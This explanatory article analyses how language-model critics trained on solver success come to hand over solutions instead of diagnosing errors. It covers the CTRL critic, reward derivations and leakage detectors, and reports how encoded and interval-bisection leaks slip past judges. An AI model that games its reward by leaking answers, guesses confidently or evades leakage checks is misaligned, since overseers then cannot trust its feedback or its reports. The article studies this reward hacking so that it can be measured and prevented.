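# Critics that hand over solutions instead of diagnosing errors

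## What is a critic trained on solver success, and what counts as handing over the solution?

A critic is a language model that reads a problem and an attempted solution and writes feedback on the attempt. Another model then uses the feedback to write a better solution. Researchers build critics because even strong language models miss some of their own mistakes, and because written feedback can give more information than a score, such as which line is wrong and why. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of such systems, compares the critic to a doctor who gives a diagnosis, and the model that repairs the output to the treatment.

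The comparison fits a critic that finds the fault, but a critic can also help by writing out the correct solution without diagnosing the error. If its training depends only on whether the final solution is right, it receives the same reward either way. The difference matters to anyone who needs the critique itself, such as a programmer deciding whether to trust a piece of code, or a developer who wants a model to learn from its errors.

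### The critique-and-revision loop

The loop starts when a model called the solver writes a first attempt at a problem. The critic reads the problem and the attempt and writes feedback, which often includes a verdict on whether the attempt is correct. A reviser, usually the solver called a second time, reads the problem, the attempt and the feedback and writes a new solution. An automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of program tests, then marks the revision right or wrong. Researchers can also test a finished critic with a held-out reviser, a model that took no part in the critic's training.

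In some versions, the critic also sees information that the reviser does not, such as the reference answer or the output of a failed test.

To train the critic, developers can turn the result of the check into its reward. This is the solver-success reward: 1 if the revised solution is correct, 0 if it is not. Write $x$ for the problem, $y'$ for the first attempt, $c$ for the feedback, $y$ for the revision and $R(y)$ for the result of the check. Training adjusts the critic's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the expected correctness of the revision:

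$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(y)], \qquad c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y'), \quad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y', c)$$

Here $Q_\theta$ is the critic and $\pi$ is the solver, which also acts as reviser and does not change during training. The feedback $c$ affects the reward only through the revision it leads to. Because no term in the formula depends directly on what the feedback contains, the critic can be rewarded for handing over the solution. The objective is still attractive because critiques are hard to score directly and solutions are easy to check.

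The average $J$ combines two movements in opposite directions. Feedback can turn a wrong attempt into a right one, and it can also talk the reviser out of a right one. Let $p$ be the share of first attempts that are right, $p_{cw}$ the probability that a wrong attempt becomes right, and $p_{cc}$ the probability that a right attempt stays right, so that right attempts become wrong at the rate $1 - p_{cc}$. Accuracy after one round is then

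$$p \cdot p_{cc} + (1 - p) \cdot p_{cw}$$

Suppose a critic repairs 30% of wrong attempts and preserves 90% of right ones. A solver that starts at 10% accuracy rises to 36%. A solver that starts at 80% falls to 78%, because it has few wrong attempts to repair and many right ones to lose. A critic for a capable solver therefore has to reliably leave right attempts alone.

### CTRL, a critic for programming problems

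*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this objective to code. The method, CTRL, uses competitive-programming problems that come with unit tests, which run a program on given inputs and compare its output with the expected one. After cleaning, 18,820 of the 26,443 problems in the original public collection remained. A revision earns the reward only if it passes every test. The solver is Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, and the critic starts as a copy of it.

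Training has two stages. In the first, a model writes critiques with the help of hints taken from the test results, and the critic learns to produce those critiques without seeing the hints. The second stage is reinforcement learning on solver success, and there the critic sees only the problem and the attempt. Xie and colleagues use group-relative training (GRPO), a method that samples several outputs for one input and favours those that score above the group's average. For each attempt the critic writes eight critiques, the solver writes one revision for each, and the tests score the revisions. Critique $i$ then receives the advantage

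$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight revisions pass, the two critiques behind them get about +1.7 each and the other six about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the group teaches the critic nothing.

On CodeContests, a benchmark of hard programming problems, the solver alone solves 7.88% of problems on the first try. It solves 11.76% after one critique from the trained critic, and 15.15% after three rounds of critique and revision. With an untrained copy of the same model as the critic, it solves only 8.36%.

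The one-round gain is 4.73 points from repaired programs minus 0.85 points from correct programs that the revision broke. Xie and colleagues describe these figures as fractions of the initially wrong and initially correct solutions, but the sum 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76 works only if both are shares of all problems. By the rates defined above, the critic repairs about 5% of wrong attempts and breaks about 11% of correct ones.

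Reinforcement learning improved both figures. After the first training stage alone, accuracy was 8.36%, with repairs adding 3.52 points and spoiled programs subtracting 3.03. The second stage added 3.4 points. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from spoiling fewer correct programs, which a critic can achieve largely by giving correct verdicts, and the rest came from additional repairs. A repair counts the same whether the critic explained the bug or supplied the new program, so the success rate alone doesn't show which the critic did.

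The idea is older than CTRL. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek et al., 2023) trained a small critic for a fixed GPT-3 and rewarded it for how closely the revised text resembled a reference text. *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke et al., 2023) rewarded a critic for the gain in an agent's score from one attempt to the next. More recently, *Critique-RL* (Xi et al., 2026) first rewards the critic for correct verdicts and only then for the success of the revision.

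### How much the feedback gives away

Suppose a solver is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. It finds 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, adds them and answers 53. But 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 are multiples of both, so the sum counts these six numbers twice. The right answer is 47. A critic could respond in any of the following ways.

| Degree of disclosure | Feedback | Work left for the reviser |
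|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "The answer is wrong." | Find the fault, understand it and repair it |
| Location | "The mistake is in the step that adds 33 and 20." | Work out why the addition fails, then repair it |
| Explanation | "The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice." | Count those multiples and correct the total |
| Prescribed fix | "Subtract 6 from your total." | One subtraction |
| Rewritten solution | "33 + 20 − 6 = 47, since six numbers are multiples of both." | Copying |
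| Bare answer | "The answer is 47." | Copying |

The order is not strict at the bottom, because the bare answer contains less information than the rewritten solution but satisfies an answer key just as well. For a programming problem, the tests run the whole program, so the rewritten solution is itself the answer. Real feedback also mixes the degrees. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method for training a small model with help from a larger one. For each error, its critiques list the paragraph, the faulty sentence and a short fix, and the reference answer follows at the end.

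How much feedback discloses is also a poor guide to how well the critic understood the attempt. A critic that knows the answer is 47 can give the verdict, the bare answer or a rewritten solution without reading the solver's reasoning. Prescribing a fix takes little more, because the critic can see that the solver's answer of 53 is 6 too high. Only the location and the explanation require the critic to find the mistake.

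Revisers can improve a good deal with little feedback. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports an experiment on 877 solutions in which a panel of models had flagged a fault. Before any retry, 57.6% had the right answer. After a retry, 71.2% were right when the feedback named only the faulty steps, and 76.2% were right when the feedback was richer. The experiment did not test retries without feedback, so part of the first gain may come from the retry itself. This does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of feedback.

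On harder problems, a bare verdict helps much less than written feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models retry up to ten times. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with written feedback from a stronger model that could see the reference solution. This was 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

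### Where diagnosis ends and handover begins

Diagnosis is feedback that identifies where the attempt goes wrong and explains why, but leaves the repair to the reviser. In the counting problem, a diagnosis stops after explaining that the sum counts multiples of 15 twice. Feedback that only marks the attempt right or wrong gives away less, but it is not a diagnosis. Handover is feedback that supplies the final answer, a rewritten solution, or a fix that the reviser only needs to carry out. Its narrowest form is answer leakage, in which the feedback states the final answer or makes it obvious.

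Few would dispute how to classify "The answer is 47." The prescribed fix is where people disagree, and both sides have a case.

"Subtract 6" arguably hands over the solution, because the reviser can follow it without learning that anything was counted twice, and the critic can write it without knowing that either. Research on tutoring tends to support this reading. Tutoring software has traditionally offered three levels of hint, which *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) credits to VanLehn's work of 2006. A pointing hint directs the student to the error, a teaching hint gives the rule the step requires, and a bottom-out hint states the answer to the step. "Subtract 6" is a bottom-out hint. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, is stricter about content. It counts a key intermediate result, or even a numeric component of the answer, as leakage,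 so the number 6 alone would probably count.

The case against is that explaining an error often means stating the fix. If a loop in a program runs one step too far, a critic can hardly explain the bug without saying that the loop should stop one step earlier. A fix to one step of a long proof may also leave most of the proof unwritten, whereas a fix in the counting problem leaves only a single subtraction. Several research designs accordingly allow fixes and forbid only the answer. The human annotators in *What if you said that differently?* (2023) had to give the location, type and description of an error and then an edit that would repair it, but they could not reveal the correct answer. Jiang and colleagues asked their feedback model to say how to reach the right answer without revealing it, and used a filter that masked the final answer wherever it appeared in full. Both "Subtract 6"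 and "33 + 20 − 6" would pass that filter.

Some researchers count even explaining the error as too much help. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a programming tutor for undergraduates that grades its help on eight levels, from encouragement alone to a complete working program. While testing it, Pisan classed naming the exact bug as excessive help. That makes sense for a tutor, because students are supposed to practise finding bugs themselves, but it makes little sense for a critic, whose job is to find them.

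Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what the feedback is for. A student needs to be left the part of the work that teaches something, while a programmer who just wants a working program may be glad to be given the fix. When a critic is being trained, it also matters whether the feedback gives any evidence that the critic found the error. "Subtract 6, because the sum counts the six multiples of 15 twice" is much better evidence than "Subtract 6", although both dictate the same repair. The longer version diagnoses the error as well as handing over the fix, and a single label of "leak" or "no leak" doesn't distinguish it from the shorter one.

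Ratings of leakage also don't measure whether the feedback is accurate. *LeanTutor* (2025), a paper on a tutor for mathematical proofs, gives an example in which raters scored three pieces of feedback on the same faulty proof from 1 to 5. The message that named an error named the wrong one, so it got the worst possible mark for accuracy, but it got the best possible mark for not giving the answer away. The message that dictated the next step got 4 for accuracy and the worst mark for leakage. This is only one example, but it shows that a critic can avoid revealing the answer and still fail to diagnose the error.

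These choices affect any count of how often critics hand over solutions. Such a count requires a leakage judge, a model or rule that labels whether each piece of feedback hands over the solution. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, told their judge to look for confidential information that "trivially helped" the student solve the problem. The result of that test depends on how much work the feedback saves, so a small fix in a long proof could pass while the same kind of fix in the counting problem is flagged. Under the rule in *EduFair-Bench*, which is based on what the feedback contains, both would be flagged if the fix revealed a key result. Two studies can therefore report different handover rates for identical feedback.

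## Why does rewarding solver success favour handing over the solution?

In the counting problem, a critic could explain that the sum counts the multiples of 15 twice, or just state that the answer is 47. It could also write "You missed a multiple of 3, so the answer is 47", which misidentifies the error but gives the correct answer. If the reviser answers 47, all three critiques earn a reward of 1.

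The solver-success reward depends only on the revision, so it cannot distinguish between these critiques. Xi et al. tried this reward and two variants before settling on the two-stage method of *Critique-RL*. One variant subtracts the correctness of the first attempt, giving $R(y) - R(y')$. The other gives 1 for repairing a wrong attempt, 0.2 for preserving a right one and 0 for a wrong revision. Neither variant scores the feedback itself. Subtracting $R(y')$ lowers the rewards of all critiques of the same attempt equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

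*ReCrit* (2026), which trains models to respond to criticism, addresses a related problem. A reward for the final answer gives the same score to a repaired attempt as to one that was right all along, so *ReCrit* scores the two cases differently. But two repairs still earn the same score, even if the model made one by using an explanation and the other by copying an answer.

The gradient that Xie and colleagues derive for CTRL shows what this does to training. Rearranged, it is

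$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_c V(c)\, \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(c \mid x, y'), \qquad V(c) = \sum_y R(y)\, \pi(y \mid x, y', c)$$

$V(c)$ is the probability that the reviser produces a correct solution after reading critique $c$. Training shifts the critic towards critiques with a high $V(c)$. It therefore favours handing over the solution if doing so leads to a correct revision more often than diagnosing the error does.

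### Comparing the two routes

Consider only attempts that are wrong. A diagnosis succeeds if the critic finds the fault, with probability $d$, and the reviser can then use the diagnosis to repair the attempt, with probability $u$. A handover succeeds if the critic can solve the problem, with probability $s$, and the reviser copies the solution, with probability $k$. Diagnosis therefore earns $d \cdot u$ on average and handover earns $s \cdot k$. Handover earns more when

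$$s \cdot k > d \cdot u, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad s > \frac{d \cdot u}{k}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $d = 0.5$, $u = 0.6$, $s = 0.4$ and $k = 0.95$. The expected reward is then 0.30 for diagnosis and 0.38 for handover. With the other values fixed, handover is rewarded more whenever $s$ is above 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32. This critic finds faults more often than it solves problems, but handover still gets more reward because the solver succeeds much more often when copying a solution than when working one out from a diagnosis.

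The comparison leaves out the chance that the reviser succeeds without help. Cupiał and colleagues found that models improved by 20.7 percentage points on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, when they could retry up to nine times without feedback. Including this chance favours diagnosis, because a reviser may still find the error itself without a useful diagnosis, but not if it copies a wrong answer. If unaided retries succeed with probability $b$, the expected rewards in the example become roughly $0.30 + 0.5b$ for diagnosis and $0.38 + 0.05b$ for handover. Diagnosis then has the higher expected reward once $b$ exceeds about 0.18.

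A critic can also hand over solutions to some problems and diagnose errors on others. If it can tell which problems it can solve, it could hand over the solutions to those, earning 0.38, and diagnose errors on the other 60%. If it finds faults as often on that 60% as on the rest, diagnosis adds 0.18, for a total of 0.56. It would probably find faults less often on problems it can't solve, so the total would be lower. Even so, the best strategy under this reward can include diagnosis as a fallback for problems the critic can't solve.

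*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on real software. Its critic advises a coding agent, a model that repairs reported bugs by running commands and editing files over many steps. On its own, the agent Qwen3-32B resolved 8.8% of 500 tasks. It resolved 26.8% with high-level advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 40.6% when Opus could also dictate concrete commands and code.

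Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference to copying. In a sample of 50 tasks, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from the critic in 23 cases when the advice was detailed, but in only one when it was high-level. They did not train Opus on solver success, so the experiment measures how well each kind of advice works, not what a critic would learn to write.

### One training update

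Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of the same wrong attempt in one group-relative update, four diagnoses and four handovers. One diagnosis and three handovers each lead to a correct revision. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each successful critique gets an advantage of +1 and each failed one gets −1.

| Critiques | Rewards | Advantages | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
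| Four diagnoses | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.5 |
| Four handovers | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +0.5 |

The successful diagnosis gets the same reinforcement as a successful handover. The critic shifts towards handover only because handovers succeeded more often in this group. The gap in success between the two is much larger here than expected rewards of 0.30 and 0.38 would usually produce. With those rewards, many groups would favour diagnosis by chance, and the shift towards handover would emerge only over many updates.

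Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) gives both formulas. Without the division, the average advantages in the example become −0.25 and +0.25, so the update still favours handover. Both versions give every token of an output the same advantage. So if a critique combines a false diagnosis with the right answer and the revision succeeds, training reinforces both.

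This derivation shows that critics have an incentive to hand over solutions, but not how often they act on it. The closest test comes from tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor using a group-relative method with eight dialogues per problem. With no penalty for revealing solutions, the tutor gave the solution away in 89.5% of dialogues, compared with 29.3% for the untrained model. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) explain that stating the answer was the easiest way to raise the reward, because the student faced the same problem again with the tutor's words still in view.

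### When the critic sees the reference answer

Developers sometimes give the critic the reference answer during training, hoping for more accurate feedback. In the model above, this raises $s$ to 1, because the critic no longer has to solve anything, and handover then earns 0.95. Diagnosis earns at most 0.60 in the example, even if the critic finds every fault.

The reference may also help with finding faults, but the evidence suggests it helps much less. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave a worked solution to three sizes of Qwen3. The solution helped a great deal when the models continued an attempt that already contained an error. The middle-sized model reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time, up from 66%. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked whether a partial attempt was right so far, the models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the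 wrong ones, and the two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Counting unreadable responses as failures lowers these figures somewhat, but the contrast between the two tasks is still large.

Writing a full critique seems to work better than giving a verdict. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, gave critics the reference solution and asked them to quote the faulty sentences in wrong attempts. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, quoted a sentence within five sentences of a known error in 57% to 67% of attempts, depending on the task. Two small models did so in 18% to 27%, partly because they paraphrased instead of quoting or ignored the required format. With the highest of these rates as a stand-in for $d$, diagnosis has a payoff of about 0.40 in the example, far below 0.95. Newer models may well find more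 of the errors, but to close the gap, the reviser would also have to get better at using a diagnosis.

However, a feedback model that knows the answer can give more useful advice without obviously handing the answer over. When Cupiał and colleagues gave the feedback model the answers to Linguini, a set of puzzles that require a model to infer new rules, the student's accuracy after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. The feedback model was told not to reveal the answer, and a judge found leaks in no more than 5% of messages. The gains were much smaller on mathematics and programming. These feedback models had also not been trained on solver success, so nothing had rewarded them for stating the answer.

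A further problem arises when the critic has to work without the reference. During training, every answer it copied from the reference was right, so it had no reason to learn when not to state an answer. If it keeps stating answers without the reference, $s$ falls to the critic's own ability to solve the problem. In the example, the critic would state a wrong answer for 60% of wrong attempts, and the reviser would copy a wrong answer in 57% of all wrong attempts. The reviser could also replace right answers with wrong ones.

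The reward gives the critic little incentive to express uncertainty instead of guessing. If the first attempt is wrong, a wrong answer from the critic earns 0, as does any other feedback that fails. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) summarises a more general version of this argument by Kalai and colleagues, who hold that language models state falsehoods partly because standard training and tests reward confident guesses over expressions of uncertainty. For a critic, guessing can lower the reward only where the reviser might have succeeded alone or was already right.

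CTRL partly illustrates what happens when the extra information disappears. When the untrained critic could see test results, it fixed programs for 3.88% of problems and broke no correct ones. Without the results, it fixed 2.30% and broke 1.82%. In the first training stage, it learned to imitate critiques based on test results it could not see. Afterwards it fixed more programs but also broke more (3.03%). However, its verdicts improved over the same stage, and the figures do not show whether the harmful critiques stated solutions or just gave bad advice.

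Studies of models that learn from privileged information look for related habits. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) describes checking for references to solutions the model cannot see and for confident answers without a derivation. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that mentions of the hidden information rose during training, but did not rise meaningfully when the model worked without that information. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check searched only for words such as "hint" and "secret", so a confident wrong answer would pass.

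### When handover stops paying

A critic that can't solve the problem has little to hand over. Gandhi and colleagues found signs of this when they trained 8-billion-parameter critics to imitate Opus. The Qwen3-32B agent solved 13.8% of tasks with the critic trained on high-level advice and 12.6% with the one trained on detailed advice, whereas with Opus itself, detailed advice had worked better. A second agent showed the same pattern, at 25.2% and 24.6%. The gaps are only six and three tasks out of 500, so they are weak evidence that high-level advice is better for a small critic, but they do suggest that the large advantage of detailed advice disappears.

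A low $s$ doesn't guarantee that diagnosis earns more than handover, though, because faults are also harder to find in hard problems. The CTRL critic started as a copy of its solver, which solves only about 8% of CodeContests problems alone. If $s$ is 0.08 on the problems that the solver failed, which is a generous guess, handover would earn about 0.076. If $u$ is 0.6, diagnosis would earn more if the critic found the fault in at least 13% of wrong programs. CTRL repaired only about 5% of wrong programs, which is low enough to be consistent with either handover or diagnosis.

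Handover also loses value if the reviser doesn't follow advice. In the example, $k$ would have to fall below 0.75 for diagnosis to earn more. But a reviser that ignores all feedback also has a lower $u$, so diagnosis comes out ahead only if the reviser resists stated answers more than explanations. Both $k$ and $u$ depend heavily on the reviser. Across pairs of thirteen models, Cupiał and colleagues found that the identity of the student explained 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in improvement, depending on the task. The students ranged from very small models to large ones, which partly explains why that share is so large. The same critic could plausibly have a strong incentive to hand over solutions with one reviser and none with another.

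Some tasks have no short answer. To hand over the solution to a competitive programming problem, the critic must write a working program. Xie and colleagues limited each critique to 768 tokens during training, which is enough for many short programs but not for long ones. A length limit does less to prevent the critic from handing over the solution when a small fix is enough. In the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, the detailed critiques averaged only about seven lines but supplied a large part of many patches.

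Equalising the rewards for handover and diagnosis does not eliminate handover, because the average advantages are then zero and training pushes the critic in neither direction. Macina and colleagues changed their test so that telling the student the answer earned no extra reward, but a tutor trained without a separate penalty still handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues.

Finally, training can only reinforce handovers that the critic actually writes. Suppose the critic hands over the solution with probability $h$ and diagnoses otherwise, and training adjusts a single parameter $z$, the log-odds of handover. The expected reward then changes with $z$ at the rate

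$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = h(1-h)(s \cdot k - d \cdot u)$$

If $h$ is zero, the rate is zero however much reward handover would earn. If $h$ is 1%, the rate is about 25 times lower than at 50%, and only about 8% of groups of eight critiques contain a handover at all. CTRL's objective also includes a small penalty for drifting from the critic's starting behaviour, which slows the change further. But CTRL's settings imply about 1.2 million critiques over the training run, from 18,820 problems, four attempts at each, eight critiques per attempt and two passes through the data. A critic that handed over the solution once in a thousand critiques would do so about 1,200 times, even if training never made handover more common.

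## How is a handover detected, and how common is it?

A training run of CTRL's size produces more than a million critiques, too many for anyone to read, so researchers rely on automatic detectors to find feedback that hands over a solution. Some detectors search the feedback for the answer or for suspicious numbers, some use a language model as a judge, and some test how much a weak model can do with the feedback.

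Any detector can miss a real handover or flag feedback that isn't one. Its sensitivity is the share of real handovers it flags, and its specificity is the share of other feedback it doesn't flag.

### Searching for the answer

The simplest detector searches the feedback for the reference answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) used one to check hints on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. The tutor model received the problem, a wrong solution and the reference solution, with instructions not to reveal the answer. The detector flagged a hint if the answer appeared as a separate number, so 147 would not count as a match for 47.

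It flagged hints for between 0.06% and 8.3% of problems, depending on the models and languages. The highest figure came from the smaller of two tutors, Llama-3.1-8B, writing in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Telugu. The larger tutor, Llama-3.3-70B, never exceeded 2.2%. These percentages include problems the student solved without a hint, so the share of hints flagged is higher. If the student had solved half the problems without one, 8.3% of problems would be 16.6% of hints. In two of their set-ups, Tonga and colleagues also looked at the hints that led to a correct revision. For most languages, almost none contained the answer, so verbatim copying probably explains little of the improvement there.

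Searching feedback for the reference answer causes false alarms when the answer is short. *Critic Feedback Behavior Analysis*, an unsigned web page with no known study behind it, reviews 51,200 rows of critic data. In one of its examples, the reference answer is 10 and the feedback describes the method as failing in "Step 10". A string search flags this feedback even though it doesn't reveal the answer.

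The search also misses any handover that doesn't state the answer. In the counting problem, a critic could write "Add the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5, then subtract the number of multiples of both." This gives the solver a complete method without mentioning the answer, 47. The web page has a similar example, from a problem whose answer is 129, in which the critic tells the solver to solve a particular quadratic equation and check the other root.

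A stricter search can reduce the false alarms. The detector in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for an answer only where formatting or wording marks it as one, such as inside a box or after "the answer should be". It would ignore the 10 in "Step 10", but it can miss an answer phrased in a way its rules don't cover, and it still can't detect a recipe for reaching the answer.

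### Flagging new numbers

A detector can also flag numbers that appear in the feedback but not in the problem. In the counting problem, this catches "Subtract 6 from your total", which a search for 47 would miss. But it also flags the correct diagnosis "The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice", because 15 is not in the problem. And it misses the recipe above, because its only numbers, 3 and 5, are in the problem.

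Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, built a more elaborate checker for an AI tutor. It restricts the answer, intermediate numbers, equations and decisive operations. The checker blocked 503 of 599 responses from a tutor based on Google's Gemini 3.5. A panel of three judge models found leakage, by majority vote, in only 181 of the 599. At least 322 of the blocked responses therefore had no leakage by the panel's judgment, though the panel may have missed some leaks.

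The checker also failed on unfamiliar leaks. On the first 200 test cases, its sensitivity was 40% and its specificity was 20%. Kadir revised the rules to fit those cases, and both rose to 100%. On 200 new cases, which tested encoded leaks, the revised checker caught none. In a later trial of 240 conversations, it intervened 99 times but stopped none of the 12 leaks the panel found.

### Asking a judge model

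A judge model can recognise a recipe, because it reads for meaning. Whether it flags one depends on its instructions, and these differ widely.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a paper on hints that guide a model's search for a solution, uses a judge that flags a hint only if it states the reference answer or something mathematically equal to it. The judge allows methods, reformulations and partial set-ups.

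*EduFair-Bench* has a much broader rule. Its human annotators marked a tutor's message as a leak if it revealed a result, concept or link in the reasoning that the student should have reached independently. Repeating content the student had already stated did not count, nor did questions or general hints about direction. Under its instructions, the judge model must also count naming the key concept, carrying out part of a computation, or giving a hint so specific that only one next thought is possible, and must choose "leak" when in doubt.

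The table applies these rules, as written, to feedback on the counting problem. "New numbers" means numbers found in neither the problem nor the attempt.

| Feedback | Search for 47 | New numbers | Narrow judge rule | Broad judge rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice." | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| "Subtract 6 from your total." | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| The recipe without numbers for the totals | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
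| "33 + 20 − 6" | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| "The answer is 47." | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |

None of the four detectors separates the explanation from the prescribed fix. The broad rule catches every handover, but only by counting the diagnosis as one too, because the diagnosis names the double counting, which is the link the student missed.

Kadir defines leakage as disclosing the answer, disclosing the decisive calculation, or narrowing the search so much that the learner no longer constructs the key step. The disclosure must also be unauthorised, so the same worked solution can be a leak in one lesson and appropriate in another. The third kind of leakage covers recipes that never state an answer, but a judge applying it has to decide what the key step is. In the counting problem, the explanation leaks the key step if that step is noticing the overlap, but not if it is working out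 the correction, which the explanation leaves to the solver.

### How far judges can be trusted

*EduFair-Bench* offers some reassurance about judge models. Three annotators labelled 180 tutor messages for answer leakage, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.87. But the annotators had refined the rule over four workshops before labelling these messages.

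Kadir's main test gave less encouraging results. It used a full release-control system, in which a rule-based checker and a second model both check the tutor's responses, and a stock reply replaces any response that either rejects. The plan was fixed and timestamped beforehand. The test covered 480 conversations, using twelve tactics for extracting the answer on each of 40 new problems. The panel majority found leakage in 42 conversations without the system and 8 with it.

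Half of the remaining leaks came from interval bisection, a tactic that narrows the range in which a number lies. No single message has to contain the answer, so a detector that reads messages one at a time can easily miss these leaks. Feedback over several rounds of revision could leak an answer in the same way.

The three judges disagreed sharply about the same conversations. Without release control, one flagged leaks in 275 of the 480 conversations (57%), another in 41 (9%) and the third in 16 (3%). All three found fewer leaks with release control, so the evidence that it helped is much stronger than the evidence for any particular leakage rate.

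Three people also rated 240 of the responses. Where they had a clear majority view, the panel had a specificity of 98.9% but a sensitivity of only 10.4%. From the reported counts, it caught about 5 of the 48 leaks that the human majority identified. The human ratings are an imperfect standard, since the raters' overall agreement was only 0.43, and Kadir added this analysis after the main test and calls it exploratory. Still, a panel that raises few false alarms can miss most of what people would call leakage. Some developers use a judge in the critic's reward, where such errors affect training as well as measurement.

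### Testing a weak model with the feedback

A different kind of detector measures what the feedback makes possible. A weak model $W$ receives the problem $x$ and the feedback $c$, but not the attempt. The detector then compares its success with its success on the problem alone:

$$G(c) = P(W \text{ correct} \mid x, c) - P(W \text{ correct} \mid x)$$

If a weak model does much better with the feedback than with the problem alone, this suggests that the feedback contains most of a solution. The comparison is essential because the weak model may be able to answer without help. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found evidence of this problem in a related test, where a language model reads an explanation of another model's behaviour and predicts that model's outputs. The predictions seemed to depend heavily on the predicting model's prior expectations about the task, and less on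 the explanation.

The idea goes back at least to *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), which treats an explanation as leaking if a model can predict the output from the explanation alone. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on hints for multiple-choice questions about images. One small model saw only the four answer options, and another saw the options and the hint. The hints never improved accuracy significantly. This is good evidence that they didn't encode the right option, but neither model saw the question. A recipe for solving a question could pass both tests, because it is useless without the question.

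Showing the weak model the problem solves that difficulty, because the model can then follow the recipe. But if the model doesn't also see the attempt, the test may miss a fix like "Subtract 6 from your total", because the model has no total to subtract from. A diagnosis like "The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice" may still be enough for it to solve the problem, so the test could rate the diagnosis as more of a handover than the fix. A weaker model would produce fewer of these false positives because it needs more explicit help, but it might also fail to carry out a long recipe.

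### The audit by Cupiał and colleagues

The leakage audit in Cupiał and colleagues' paper is closer to the critic's situation, because its feedback models comment on failed attempts that a student model then revises. The judge was a language model that was given the reference solution, the student's answer and the feedback. The audit covered two of the paper's four tasks, the Omni-MATH olympiad problems and the Linguini puzzles. The student was always Gemma 4 26B, while the feedback model varied.

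The judge flagged at most 5% of messages. Feedback models that saw the answer or the full solution leaked more often than those that saw neither, and the difference was mostly among smaller models.

The 5% is hard to interpret without the judge's error rates, which Cupiał and colleagues do not report. If $\pi$ is the true share of handovers, the share that a judge flags is

$$a = \pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \pi)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

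The second model in Kadir's system had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 96% on the encoded leaks. If the judge in this audit had the same error rates, a flagged share of 5% would imply a true share of about 1.3%. If it had the error rates of Kadir's panel against human raters, the same flagged share would imply about 42%. These are not estimates of the audit's true leakage rate, because the judge's own error rates are missing, but they show how much the estimate depends on those rates.

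The judge could also miss some handovers because its instructions are worded in terms of "confidential information". A feedback model with no access to the reference can still solve the problem itself and hand over the result, and the judge could reasonably conclude that nothing confidential had leaked.

The rate is also per message, and a student could receive up to nine messages on one problem. If each message had an independent 5% chance of a leak, a student who received all nine would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one leak.

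### A handover that never states the answer

A dialogue in the same paper shows how much a message can reveal without stating the answer. The task is from ARC-AGI1, a set of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In this puzzle, the output contains four copies of a shape, arranged as the arms of a cross. The student, Gemma 4 31B, treated two of the arms as mirror images.

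The feedback model, GPT-OSS-120B, had instructions to point out the mistake without revealing the final answer. It replied that the student had used the wrong transformations, then gave the right one for every arm. The left arm is the original shape, the top arm is rotated 90 degrees clockwise, the right arm 180 and the bottom arm 270. It also explained how the dimensions of the rotated arms change, and repeated all four transformations at the end. The student's next grid was correct.

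The feedback did not state the final answer, a 17-by-17 grid, but it supplied the whole rule, and the puzzle mainly tests whether the student can infer that rule. The student still had to find the shape's boundaries, rotate it and place the copies, which takes care but is mostly execution. A rule against stating the answer is least effective in cases like this, where the answer is long and the idea behind it fits in a sentence.

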